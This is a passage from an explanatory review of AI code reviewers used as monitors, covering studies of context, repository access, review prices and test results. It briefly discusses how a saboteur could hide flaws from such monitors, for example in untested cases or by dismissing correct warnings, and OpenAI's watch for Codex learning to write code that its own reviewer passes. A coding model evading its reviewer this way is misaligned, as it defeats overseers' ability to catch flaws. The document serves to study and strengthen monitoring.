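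Lu and colleagues tested the four versions on 45 faults that had cost the company money, each in the merge request (pull request) that introduced it. The changes were large, averaging 417 added lines in eight C++ files. The table gives the percentage of the 45 faults that Llama 3.1 405B reported, which the paper calls key bug inclusion. The first three result columns are averages over three runs of a single reviewer. In the last column, three reviewers' comments go through a merging step and a final check by the same model.

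| Code shown | All comments | Top five | Top three | Three reviewers, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diff | 23.7% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Parent Function | 31.9% | 14.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Left Flow | 37.0% | 25.9% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Full Flow | 39.3% | 25.9% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

With all comments kept, the reviewer found about 18 of the faults with Full Flow and about 11 with the diff. The gap is larger than the variation between runs, since Full Flow's worst run (37.8%) beat the diff's best (28.9%). But it shrinks from 15.6 points to 2.2 when the reviewer may keep only three comments. This is the same pattern as in the Go study, here on real faults and with a different model. The extra code helped the model find more, but most of the benefit didn't show up when the answer was short.

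Step-by-step instructions seem to have helped with ranking too. With Left Flow, they barely changed what a single reviewer found when all comments counted. But when the system merged the top five comments from each of three reviewers, the number of faults found rose from 8 without the instructions to 14 with them. With only the diff, the number fell from 7 to 6.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Left Flow beats Full Flow in some settings because longer input distracts the model. The evidence for this is weak because Full Flow found slightly more faults before filtering and the same number after the final check. Length does not explain Parent Function's results either. It added the most code of the four, according to the paper's measurements of running time, yet did worse than both flows.

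The kind of fault made a bigger difference. After the final check, Left Flow had caught eight of the 31 security errors, which include null pointers and reads outside an array, while Parent Function had caught one. Of the 12 logic errors, Parent Function caught four and Left Flow one. The numbers are small, but they fit what each version shows the reviewer, since Left Flow's slice follows a value closely and Parent Function's whole function makes it easier to see what the code is for. A saboteur can choose either kind of fault, which is a reason to combine several versions, as the paper suggests.

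The paper's "false alarm rate" is the share of comments that do not concern the known fault, so other correct comments count as false alarms. Before filtering, the rate was between 94% and 97% for all four versions. After the final check, it fell to 75% for Left Flow and 90% for the diff. Every merge request contained a fault, so the test did not measure how often the system would flag a sound change. A review took a median of 6.2 minutes on a server with eight graphics processors.

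### The text of the issue or the surrounding code

Both studies added code, whereas Hu and colleagues asked whether a reviewer gains more from the text that explains a change. Their benchmark, ContextCRBench, pairs each hunk with the issue it was meant to resolve, the pull request's title and description, and the enclosing function or class before and after the change. They ran eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 on 1,080 hunks and concluded that the text usually helps more than the code.

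The three tasks were to judge whether a hunk needed further review, to find the line that a human reviewer had commented on, and to write the comment. The table gives averages for the four closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and four open ones.

| Added to the hunk | Correct judgement, closed models | Right line ranked first, closed models | Right line ranked first, open models |
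|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.2% | 16.4% | 20.0% |
| Issue | 45.3% | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Pull request text | 49.7% | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| Issue and pull request text | 50.5% | 18.5% | 19.6% |
| Code before and after | 42.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| All of these | 50.1% | 17.4% | 18.5% |

The paper's most striking gain is in the first column, where random guessing would score 50% because half of the hunks came from merged pull requests and half from unmerged ones. Without context, the closed models were wrong far more often than chance would explain, which suggests that the merge decision was a poor answer key for what they were judging. Adding the text raised their scores only to about chance. GPT-4o's scores imply that, with both texts, it gave the same answer for almost nine in ten hunks, regardless of whether the pull request had been merged. No model exceeded 53.6% with any combination of context.

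Finding the line is closer to a monitor's job. On this task, the issue text raised the closed models' scores by 2.5 points, the surrounding code did not help, and the open models gained nothing from either. The closed models did about as well with the old version of the code as with the new one, ranking the right line first in 16.3% and 16.5% of cases respectively. That counts against the idea that *SWE-PRBench*'s file prompts lowered scores because they showed old code, although those prompts were for a different task.

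Hu and colleagues scored the models' comments by how many words they shared with the human reviewer's. The closed models' score rose from 17.7 to 18.7 with both texts and to 18.1 with the code. The texts may have raised the score partly by supplying words that the human reviewer also used.

The case for text over code therefore rests on older models being slightly better at finding lines with it. The issue is still worth showing to a monitor because it records what the change was meant to do. The pull request's description is less dependable, because the author of the change writes it.

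### Earlier reviews as examples

A project's past reviews can show a reviewer what the team objects to. *LAURA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to search almost 300,000 reviewed changes for the diffs most similar to the new one, and put up to two of them in the prompt with the comments people had made on them. The prompt also contained the enclosing function, the pull request's text and detailed instructions. Experienced programmers compared the model's comments with the human reviewer's on 384 changes.

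GPT-4o's review at least partly matched the human review in 42.2% of cases when the prompt included everything, compared with 30.7% for a plain prompt with only the diff. Removing the past reviews lowered this to 37.8%, removing the function and pull request text to 37.5%, and removing the instructions to 37.2%. Each removal therefore lost about 17 to 19 matches, and *LAURA* reports no test of whether differences of that size could be due to chance. Without the instructions, the model sometimes reviewed the old diff instead of the new one.

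Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking tool Jira, tried the same idea on customers' pull requests. Zou describes the trial in *Improving Code Reviewer with Atlassian PR Context* (2026). The reviewer, Rovo Dev, looks up the Jira issue behind a pull request and searches for similar past issues in the same repository. If it finds a close enough match, it adds the earlier pull request's diff, review comments, or both to its context.

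The trial ran from March 5 to 12, 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 15,616 reviews in four groups. The resolution rate is the share of the reviewer's comments that led the author to change the code.

| Group | Reviews | Comments per review | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7,777 | 2.28 | 31.92% |
| Past diffs and comments | 875 | 2.11 | 41.90% |
| Past diffs only | not published | not published | 36.86% |
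| Fourth group, presumably past comments only | not published | not published | not published |

The last two groups account for the remaining 6,964 reviews. With past diffs and comments, authors acted on about 0.88 comments per review, compared with 0.73 in the control group, so the rate did not rise merely because the reviewer posted fewer comments. The input grew by 24%, from 703,000 to 871,000 tokens per review, while the reviewer's tool calls fell from 40.4 to 37.2.

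With this many comments, a ten-point difference is too large to be chance, but the groups may not be comparable. The control group has almost exactly half of the reviews. If the other three groups had split the rest evenly, each would have had about 2,600, so the 875 may be only the reviews for which the tool found a similar issue. Atlassian selected cases this way in an earlier internal trial. In that trial, 34 of the 120 reviews in the test group received past material, and the reported gain applies to those 34. Pull requests with a close precedent may be more routine, and comments on them may be easier to act on even without the added history.

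An offline test avoided this problem by comparing the same 220 cases with and without the past material. Precision rose from 5.9% to 8.3% and recall from 7.3% to 9.8%, but neither rise was statistically significant. The method also seldom applied. Of 2,620 cases with a linked Jira issue, only those 220 had a sufficiently similar predecessor with both a diff and comments. Searching other repositories as well raised the number to 245.

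Even if the whole gain is real, it is in usefulness to developers. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026), a paper on the same tool, counts a comment as resolved when the lines it refers to change in the next commit. Developers resolve comments that are specific and easy to fix. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, they act on 36% to 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, and less often on comments about design. Zou's examples of what the past reviews added include comments about a type qualifier, inconsistent spacing and a duplicated keyword, and a more serious one about web responses that the code never checked.

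The resolution rate also depends on whether the code's author cooperates. A saboteur could dismiss a correct warning, and the comment would then count against the reviewer. A flaw that the reviewer never mentions does not affect the rate.

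## Letting the reviewer search the repository and run code

A retrieval tool selects related code before the review begins, when nobody knows what the fault might be. A review agent can read the diff first, suspect a fault, and then open a file or run a command to check it. The agents in *AACR-Bench* found far fewer known problems than models reading single hunks, partly because they were instructed to leave out anything uncertain. OpenAI reports a much better result for its own reviewer.

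### GPT-5 with and without the repository

Trębacz and colleagues built the reviewer as part of Codex. They note that most earlier tools gave the model only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is the fastest kind of review, but it often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the program. When they gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than with the diff alone. Improving both at once is unusual, since a reviewer normally finds more issues by commenting more, which also tends to raise more false alarms. The improvement may come from the agent's ability to test its suspicions. If it suspects a missing check, it can look for it and then either drop the comment or make it definite.

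According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers rated the correctness and importance of review comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. Even with only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments, but it also raised many false alarms.

This design measures precision better than recall. The engineers rated only what the models wrote, so a flaw that no model mentioned would not lower any model's score. The comments are also hard to rate. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Several times, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. A rater who didn't spend that hour would record a false alarm, and this probably happens most often with comments about faults that span several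 files.

The comparison also doesn't show which kind of access helped, because GPT-5 received search and execution together. Only controlled tests of execution results can separate the two. The specialised reviewer, GPT-5-Codex, also has training for code review, which Trębacz and colleagues credit with a further improvement. The gap between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5 given only the diff therefore overstates how much repository access helped.

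### What agents do with the access

Yang and colleagues gave every agent the repository, so their study has no diff-only condition. Across ten models, the agents spent 39% of their turns reading files, 36% searching, and only 8% running code, so their good scores come mostly from reading.

Running code sometimes helped. On a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program's page reader on them and reported that the reader found IDs on only two of nine livestream pages. On a change to GitExtensions, a tool for working with Git, the model installed the development kit and built a small test project to prove that a library file was missing from the finished package. Yang and colleagues had restricted internet access, but evidently not completely. An agent with web access could cheat by looking up how a public project later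 fixed a bug, though an AI-assisted audit of the logs found no cheating.

In the logs, agents using the six large models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail at diagnosis rather than retrieval.

That conclusion is too strong. The faulty file is normally one that the pull request changed, so an agent will open it when it reads the change. In the spending-limit example, an agent could open the file with the lookup function, never find the payment code, and still count as having retrieved what it needed.

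Another of their results suggests that even with access to the repository, agents have more trouble with bugs that can't be confirmed from the diff alone. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when confirming it required other files, project knowledge or running the program. For example, if agents caught half of the less visible bugs, this odds ratio would mean they caught about 72% of the visible ones.

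Private code was harder still, with performance falling by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two repositories at a large company. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models could not have seen this code in training, and the repositories were far larger, averaging over 100,000 source files instead of about 3,000. A monitor inside a company would face similar conditions.

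### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI does not want its reviewer to report every possible problem. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool, and they accept "modestly reduced recall" in return for comments that people trust. Their formula for the value of a comment is

```
value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F
```

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if so, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

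```
p = (V + F) / (S + F)
```

Suppose a bug would take 120 minutes to repair after release, checking the reviewer's comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm loses the equivalent of another 20 minutes through needless work and lost trust. A reviewer that is 60% sure should comment, since the expected saving is 0.6 × 120 − 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 54 minutes. At 5% confidence, the same calculation gives −23 minutes, so the reviewer should stay silent. The break-even point is 30/140, or about 21%. A comment about a typo that would take two minutes to fix has negative value even if it is certainly correct.

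If the 5% suspicion instead concerns a planted flaw that would cause a loss of 10,000 minutes, the value becomes 500 − 10 − 19 = 471, and the break-even point falls to 0.3%. The formula therefore allows a sabotage monitor to report even weak suspicions. But a reviewer tuned to the losses from ordinary bugs and then relied on to catch sabotage will suppress suspicions that would be well worth an hour of somebody's time.

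In the earlier example, where one change in a thousand was flawed, only 2.0% of the more cautious reviewer's reports were correct. Using the times above for checking reports and handling false alarms, those reports would still save work overall if a missed flaw caused more than about 25 hours of work. But the formula values each comment separately, and false alarms probably do more harm as they accumulate and people stop reading the comments.

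OpenAI makes a similar distinction between the reviewer it ships and the automated checks it uses to train coding models. The training checks may be over-sensitive, since their priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. That priority partly applies to a sabotage monitor too, but people still have to follow up on its reports.

The study by Yang and colleagues gives an idea of how much recall a reviewer loses by reporting sparingly. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, has a default review prompt that asks only for important findings. The researchers replaced it with one that asks for comprehensive findings ranked by severity. For GPT-5.6 Sol, recall within the top ten findings rose from 66.6% to 74.2% on bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge, and from 51.8% to 57.8% on bugs that people found later. The average review grew by only one or two findings and cost slightly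 less. Merging five separate reviews produced almost the same recall but cost more than five times as much as one review.

Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the new prompt when only its top five findings were counted, and between one and two points when the top ten were. It already wrote about six findings per review, roughly twice as many as Sol, so it was probably leaving out fewer.

### More effort on the same change

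Trębacz and colleagues tested how a review agent's token budget affects its performance on changes to OpenAI's own code. They took problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the changes with different budgets. Even when it used only a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the severe problems. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration (how closely the reviewer's confidence matched its accuracy).

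Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code written by Codex, and it fell faster on the Codex-written code as the budget was cut. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that AI-written code may be harder to verify. Another possible reason is that the reviewer and the author are the same underlying model, so a misunderstanding that caused a bug could also make the reviewer miss it. Either way, an operator who sets the budget by testing on human-written code could set it too low for AI-written code.

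An AI reviewer had already found every problem in this test, so the test is easier than real use. It can't measure recall on flaws that such reviewers tend to miss, or count new findings made with a larger budget. Yang and colleagues used bugs that people had found, and recall rose substantially with effort. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, went from about 36% recall at the lowest effort setting to 57% at the highest, at 23 times the cost.

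Models also differ in how long they keep looking. Half of Sol's reviews had ended by turn 17, and half of Opus 5's by turn 35. This may explain part of the difference in their recall, and it means two monitors with the same access can examine quite different amounts of code.

### How authors respond at OpenAI

By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as OpenAI's own. Authors change the code in response to 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on those Codex wrote entirely. Trębacz and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code.

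The seven-point gap could mean that comments on AI-written code are less accurate, or that people who delegate the writing respond differently to criticism of it. Like Atlassian's resolution rate, neither percentage accounts for faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix, which is better evidence about accidental faults. That measure would reveal little about planted flaws, because a saboteur would try to make sure nobody had a reason to fix them.

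Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that Codex is learning to write code that its own reviewer will pass. They say there is no clean, direct way to measure this, so they compare how often the reviewer finds something worth fixing in AI-written and human-written changes. A fall in findings on AI-written code could mean either that the code had improved or that the reviewer had become easier to evade.

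### Deployed reviewers and their prices

Other companies have also moved from giving the reviewer a fixed prompt to letting agents explore the code. Anthropic's product sends several agents through the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a further step checks each suspected problem against how the code behaves, to filter out false positives. The system removes duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them on the pull request. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

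For smaller or more occasional jobs, Anthropic sells a deeper on-demand review called ultrareview, which independently reproduces every finding before reporting it. A review typically takes 5 to 15 minutes and costs $5 to $25. The default size limit for a change is 500 files and 8,000 lines.

The next table lists these prices alongside Yang and colleagues' measurements, averaged over their two groups of 500 open-source tasks. Recall counts only the top five findings.

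| Reviewer | Cost per review | Time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | $15–25 | 20 min | no figure given |
| Anthropic's ultrareview | $5–25 | 5–15 min | no figure given |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Opus 5 | $2.97 | 9.8 min | 71.9% |
| Copilot CLI, GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.77 | 4.5 min | 57.3% |
| Copilot CLI, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.62 | 3.7 min | 55.9% |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.24 | 2.5 min | 33.0% |

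Luna had nearly the same recall as Sol at about a third of the cost. Opus 5 cost much more in Claude Code than in Copilot CLI because it started an average of nine helper agents per review there. Even with the extra agents, Claude Code did worse overall than Copilot CLI.

Checking 10,000 changes would cost a team $150,000 to $250,000 with Anthropic's Code Review and about $30,000 with Copilot CLI using Opus 5. If ten of those changes contained planted flaws and the monitor caught four, each catch would cost roughly $50,000 with Code Review and $7,400 with Copilot CLI, excluding time spent on false alarms. These figures assume the two tools have equal recall, which nobody has tested.

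Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports results from the company's own engineers. Substantive review comments now appear on 54% of its pull requests, up from 16%. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% get findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. For changes of fewer than 50 lines, the figures are 31% and 0.5. Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but precision may be below 99% because an engineer may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it. The post doesn't report how many flaws the reviewer missed.

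One of its examples resembles an inserted flaw. A one-line change to a production service looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. Code Review marked it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. In another case, while reviewing a change to the storage software TrueNAS, the reviewer found an older bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping stored encryption keys.

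OpenAI publishes a review prompt for teams that want to run Codex on their own servers. It limits the review to issues that the pull request introduces, so a reviewer using it might have left out the TrueNAS bug. This limit keeps the comments relevant to the author, but an operator might want a monitor to report old flaws too, since they could be the result of earlier sabotage. The prompt also requires a verdict on the whole change and a confidence score from 0 to 1, which an operator could use to decide which changes need a closer look.

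In OpenAI's example set-up, the model receives the diff with five unchanged lines around each edit and can open the rest of the repository, which is enough to find the payment line. But its environment is read-only, so many test suites couldn't run because they write files. "Repository access" in a product description therefore doesn't guarantee that the reviewer can run code to check a suspected flaw.

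GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot code review, is also an agent that gathers context from the repository. GitHub (2026) announced that each review would use minutes of paid computing time on its servers from June 1, 2026. GitHub's *How model pricing works* adds that customers also pay for the tokens and that GitHub chooses the model without disclosing it. A team that measures how well Copilot detects flaws therefore cannot be sure that the same model will do next month's reviews.

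Accuracy figures are available for two industrial systems, but again they cover only the comments the systems made. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a four-agent reviewer at Ericsson, where developers rated 96% of 206 findings correct and 69% of the correct ones important enough to fix. A reviewer at ByteDance had a precision of 75%.

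In their own study, the researchers examined why some reviews use more tokens than others. Five agents, four to review and one to fix, processed 465 pull requests by coding agents, and the researchers repeated this with three models. They compared token use with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how maintainable a file is. (CodeScene, which employs one of the researchers, sells the tool that calculates it.) For changes of the same size, each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. At those rates, a typical healthy change, at 9.7, would use about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, at 2.8.

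The agents took more turns on unhealthy code but did not write more comments. The association between code health and turns disappeared once Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for file length, so the extra turns probably come from reading long files. An operator therefore can't fully predict the cost of a review from the size of the diff when the reviewer can open any file.

Anthropic's Code Review also skips reviews once a customer reaches its monthly spending limit, and posts a notice on the pull request. A failed or timed-out review doesn't block the merge either, and neither do the reviewer's findings. These are sensible defaults for a tool that helps programmers, but a team using it to guard against sabotage would need its own rule to hold back unreviewed changes. Anthropic explains how to read the findings automatically for this purpose.

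### A map of the repository

An agent that can open any file still has to decide where to look. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, and began by giving the agent a single large instruction file, AGENTS.md. The file took up context space that the task and the relevant code needed, and it had so many rules that the agent could not tell which ones mattered. It also went out of date quickly, and the team had no good way to check it automatically.

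Lopopolo advises giving Codex "a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual". The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines that point to a directory of documents on the program's architecture, designs and plans. Automated checks look for broken links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly proposes fixes.

For the spending-limit change, such a map could lead the reviewer to a page requiring payments to stop when account data is missing. But the map would have to connect account limits with payments, because a reviewer looking at a change to an account file might never open documents listed only under "payments".

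The advice is based on one team's experience rather than a measured comparison. It mainly concerns writing code, although the same team leaves most of its reviewing to agents. Anthropic similarly warns that a long REVIEW.md, the file in which customers tell Code Review what to look for, dilutes the most important rules. Both the advice and the warning fit the finding that text that distracts a model can do more harm than length alone.

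A short map also can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Lopopolo points out that the agent can't see a decision made in a chat thread, so the team moved such decisions into the repository. The team also gave Codex access to the running program. Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs, so it can reproduce a fault that it would otherwise have to infer from the code.

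## Giving the reviewer test results

A reviewer that can't run code can still use the results of tests that someone else ran. Many projects already run their tests on every pull request, so adding the results to the reviewer's prompt takes little extra work.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's author expected. A pass shows that the program gave the expected output for that input, but not that it handles untested inputs correctly. For instance, a test of an account that has a limit passes both before and after the spending-limit change.

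Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. If a flaw affects a share *q* of inputs and *n* tests use inputs picked at random, the chance that every test passes is

```
(1 − q)^n
```

If a flaw affects one input in 1,000, 50 tests on random inputs would all pass 95% of the time. Programmers usually test cases they think might go wrong, which makes honest mistakes easier to catch. But a saboteur who has read the tests can put the flaw in a case they don't cover.

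### Six models and 1,036 short programs

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured how much test results help. The study replicates *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which found that models reject a lot of correct code when they check it against its written requirement without running it. The programs are short functions in Python and Java, 424 of them correct and 612 buggy after an audit of the labels.

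Six small current models reviewed every program and had to give a verdict, explain any fault and propose a fix. In one condition, the prompt also listed the examples from the requirement, with the value the program returned for each, the expected value and whether the two matched. The table gives each model's false-alarm rate.

| Model | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.4% | 27.8% |
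| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 5.2% | 3.8% |

The test results lowered the rate by an average of 1.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7), less than the five points Farrag had set before the main run as the smallest change that would matter in practice. The instructions made a bigger difference. The models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when the prompt gave no results and asked only for a verdict, and 14.4% when it gave the results but also asked for an explanation and a fix.

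Two stronger models did not benefit. Qwen 3.7 Plus's false-alarm rate stayed the same, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 2.4 points. Some of the answers Opus gave with test results came through different software. Without those answers, the rise was 1.3 points, which could be chance.

Without test results, the six models accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs, or about 29 out of 3,672 judgements. With results, they rejected 22 of those 29 but accepted five that they had previously rejected, which left about 12. The acceptance rate fell by only 0.5 points because the models missed so few bugs to begin with, but more than half of the misses were removed. A similar proportional reduction would be valuable on real pull requests, where Claude Opus 5 left between 20% and 36% of known bugs out of its top five findings, but this experiment can't show that it would carry over.

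The models missed so little because they could trace such short programs without running them. One buggy function was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by calling itself with smaller ones. Claude Haiku traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and saw that the function would then keep calling itself with the same numbers forever. Running a test would have shown the same failure. A model can't trace an example so easily in a program with many files, so test results would help more there.

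### Tests that never ran

Farrag's audit found that many of the original labels were unreliable. One of the sources, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), stores its tests in roughly this form:

```
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3) == 9
    assert candidate(4) == 16
    assert candidate(5) == 25
```

This code defines a function called `check` but never calls it, so Python runs none of the three comparisons and reports no error. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. Once Farrag added the missing call, no buggy program passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries failed. (The same program can appear in several entries.) The tests from another source, QuixBugs, did run, but 35 of its 40 buggy programs passed them.

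Stronger tests removed some of the mislabelled programs before the experiment, but Farrag later found that 79 of the 424 "correct" programs gave wrong answers on valid inputs. Many of the Java programs mishandled very large numbers or the remainders of negative numbers. The models had often been right to reject these programs. In one group of 39 programs, at least one model had identified the actual defect in 29 of them.

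With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate without test results drops from 16.0% to 5.9%. More than two thirds of the apparent false alarms were correct warnings. The corrected rate may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The rate is 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numeric limit are counted as correct instead of defective. An operator measuring false alarms on real changes would face the same labeling problem, since changes "believed to be sound" may contain faults that only the reviewer has noticed.

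The correction also shrinks the apparent effect of the test results on false alarms, from a reduction of 1.5 percentage points to one of 0.4, with an interval that includes zero. The test results led to 39 fewer rejections in 2,536 judgements under the original labels, but only about eight fewer in 2,062 under the corrected ones. The other 474 judgements are the six models' verdicts on the 79 defective programs, so about 31 of the 39 lost rejections were of code that really was faulty.

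This suggests that passing examples can lead a reviewer to drop a correct warning. A program that overflows on large numbers will still pass examples with small ones. But the way Farrag found the defects exaggerates the effect. The search concentrated on programs that models had rejected when given no test results, and their verdicts vary between runs. Of 167 rejections that Farrag sampled twice, 28 became acceptances the second time. Some of the 31 would probably have disappeared if the models had reviewed the same prompts again.

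### Being told that the tests passed

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect. It uses SWE-bench, a benchmark where AI agents try to resolve real GitHub issues and succeed if their code passes the projects' own tests. Six reviewers judged 122 attempts by GPT-5.4, 90 of which had failed the official tests. Most of the failures came from missing code, which is hard to spot in a diff.

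One patch (proposed fix) was supposed to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The agent wrote a check of the form

```
if value not in (True, False): raise an error
```

In Python, 1 equals `True`, so the check still lets 1 through. A test that uses a word such as "yes" would pass, and only a test that uses a number like 1 would fail.

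In the first condition, reviewers worked from notes that a program had compiled about each patch, including changed code, a list of requirements and unchecked warnings about what might be missing. In the second, they also learned whether the official tests had passed. The table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", which counts as neither a catch nor a false alarm.

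| Reviewer | Unchecked notes | With official results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 75% | 98% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% / 66% | 96% / 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% / 44% | 91% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% / 41% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% / 19% | 90% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 100% / 0% |

When given test results, five of the six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. However, the same tests were used to decide which judgments were correct. The prompt told the reviewers to reject a patch if the relevant tests had failed, and to accept it if they had passed and there was no concrete reason to reject it. A perfect score therefore shows only that a model can read a result and follow an instruction. Guo and colleagues present the figures as an upper bound on how much test results could help, since no deployed reviewer has tests that settle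 whether a patch is acceptable.

The researchers used a separate set of patches to decide, for each reviewer, whether to keep the unchecked warnings alongside the test results. The two reviewers that kept them, Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B, still raised false alarms, while the other four raised none. Unchecked warnings may lead a reviewer to raise a false alarm despite a clear test result, although the models also differ in other ways.

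Llama also misread results. Another set contained 61 correct patches, and it rejected ten of them even though the prompt showed that the official tests had passed. Its explanations described the tests as failed but cited the lines that recorded a pass. In one case the model seems to have confused the results with the issue's description of how the program used to fail. Guo and colleagues recommend having ordinary software act on a clear result instead of having a small model interpret it.

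*How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. According to Farrag's summary, simply telling two judge models that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgements.

The two findings are compatible, because the value of a pass depends on how many flawed changes would also pass:

```
odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before ×
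    (share of flawed changes that pass) / (share of sound changes that pass)
```

By definition, no flawed patch in the study by Guo and colleagues passed its tests, so a pass reduced the odds of a flaw to zero. If flawed changes pass as often as sound ones, a pass doesn't change the odds. Research on patch correctness usually starts with patches that have already passed their tests. If Zhan and colleagues did the same, every patch had passed, so the judges were right to ignore the statement that a patch had passed, because it could not help them tell good patches from bad.

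A reviewer that sees the tests' inputs and outputs can judge how much a pass proves. It can notice that every test used an account with a limit, or that the list of results is empty because nothing ran. It can also catch a wrong test, which it could not do if told only "passed". One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and gives 4 as the answer for 5. But 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5, so the test passes a program that returns 4 and fails a correct one.

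None of these studies compares showing the reviewer test outputs with telling it only that the same code passed. Farrag's study came close by accident, when an error replaced the individual outputs for the Java programs with a single summary line, but the published comparison uses only the corrected run. Saying only that the code passed might also mislead some models. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models judging code respond to surface features that should not affect whether it is correct.

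### Tests written for the review

When a change adds new behaviour, the project's existing tests may not cover it. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model write a test from the issue and the patch. They kept the test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. The system then accepted the patch if the test passed on the new code and rejected it if the test still failed. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed the cases that such checks did not decide.

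On 121 of the GPT-5.4 attempts, this system had a recall of 76% but a false-alarm rate of 66%. When no automatic check produced an answer, the case went to Llama. This happened in 85 of the 121 cases, and Llama's judgments on them produced 19 of the system's 21 false alarms. The false-alarm rate was therefore high mainly because the system seldom obtained a usable test result.

When a generated test gave a result, a failure was more informative than a pass. Excluding attempts that changed no code, about 70% of all patches were defective, and a failed test raised that chance only to 82%. Of the patches that passed, 30% were acceptable, about the same share as in the whole sample, so a pass added no information. The counts are also tiny. The percentages are consistent with nine correct rejections out of 11 and three correct acceptances out of ten.

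For another Django issue, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the patch, as it should for a correct fix. But the test covered only part of the required behaviour, and the patch failed the official tests. An agent's own tests, which appear in its work record, can also be too narrow, because the agent may overlook the same things when testing the code as it did when writing it.

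### Changes that pass and still misbehave

SWE-bench's official tests, which served as the answer key above, also miss faults. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers edited when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the projects' tests and found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed were wrong.

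*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that generated tests found differences from the developers' fix in 260 of 877 passing patches. It also reports that the wider set of project tests had missed 215 of these. A difference does not always mean that a patch is wrong. When people examined 77 of the suspicious patches, they judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

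Some tests check only the function where the problem appeared. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a change to Django's `escape()`, which makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns addresses in text into links and depends on how the text is escaped, so it needed a matching change. One patch left out the second change and still passed because the tests never called `urlize()`.

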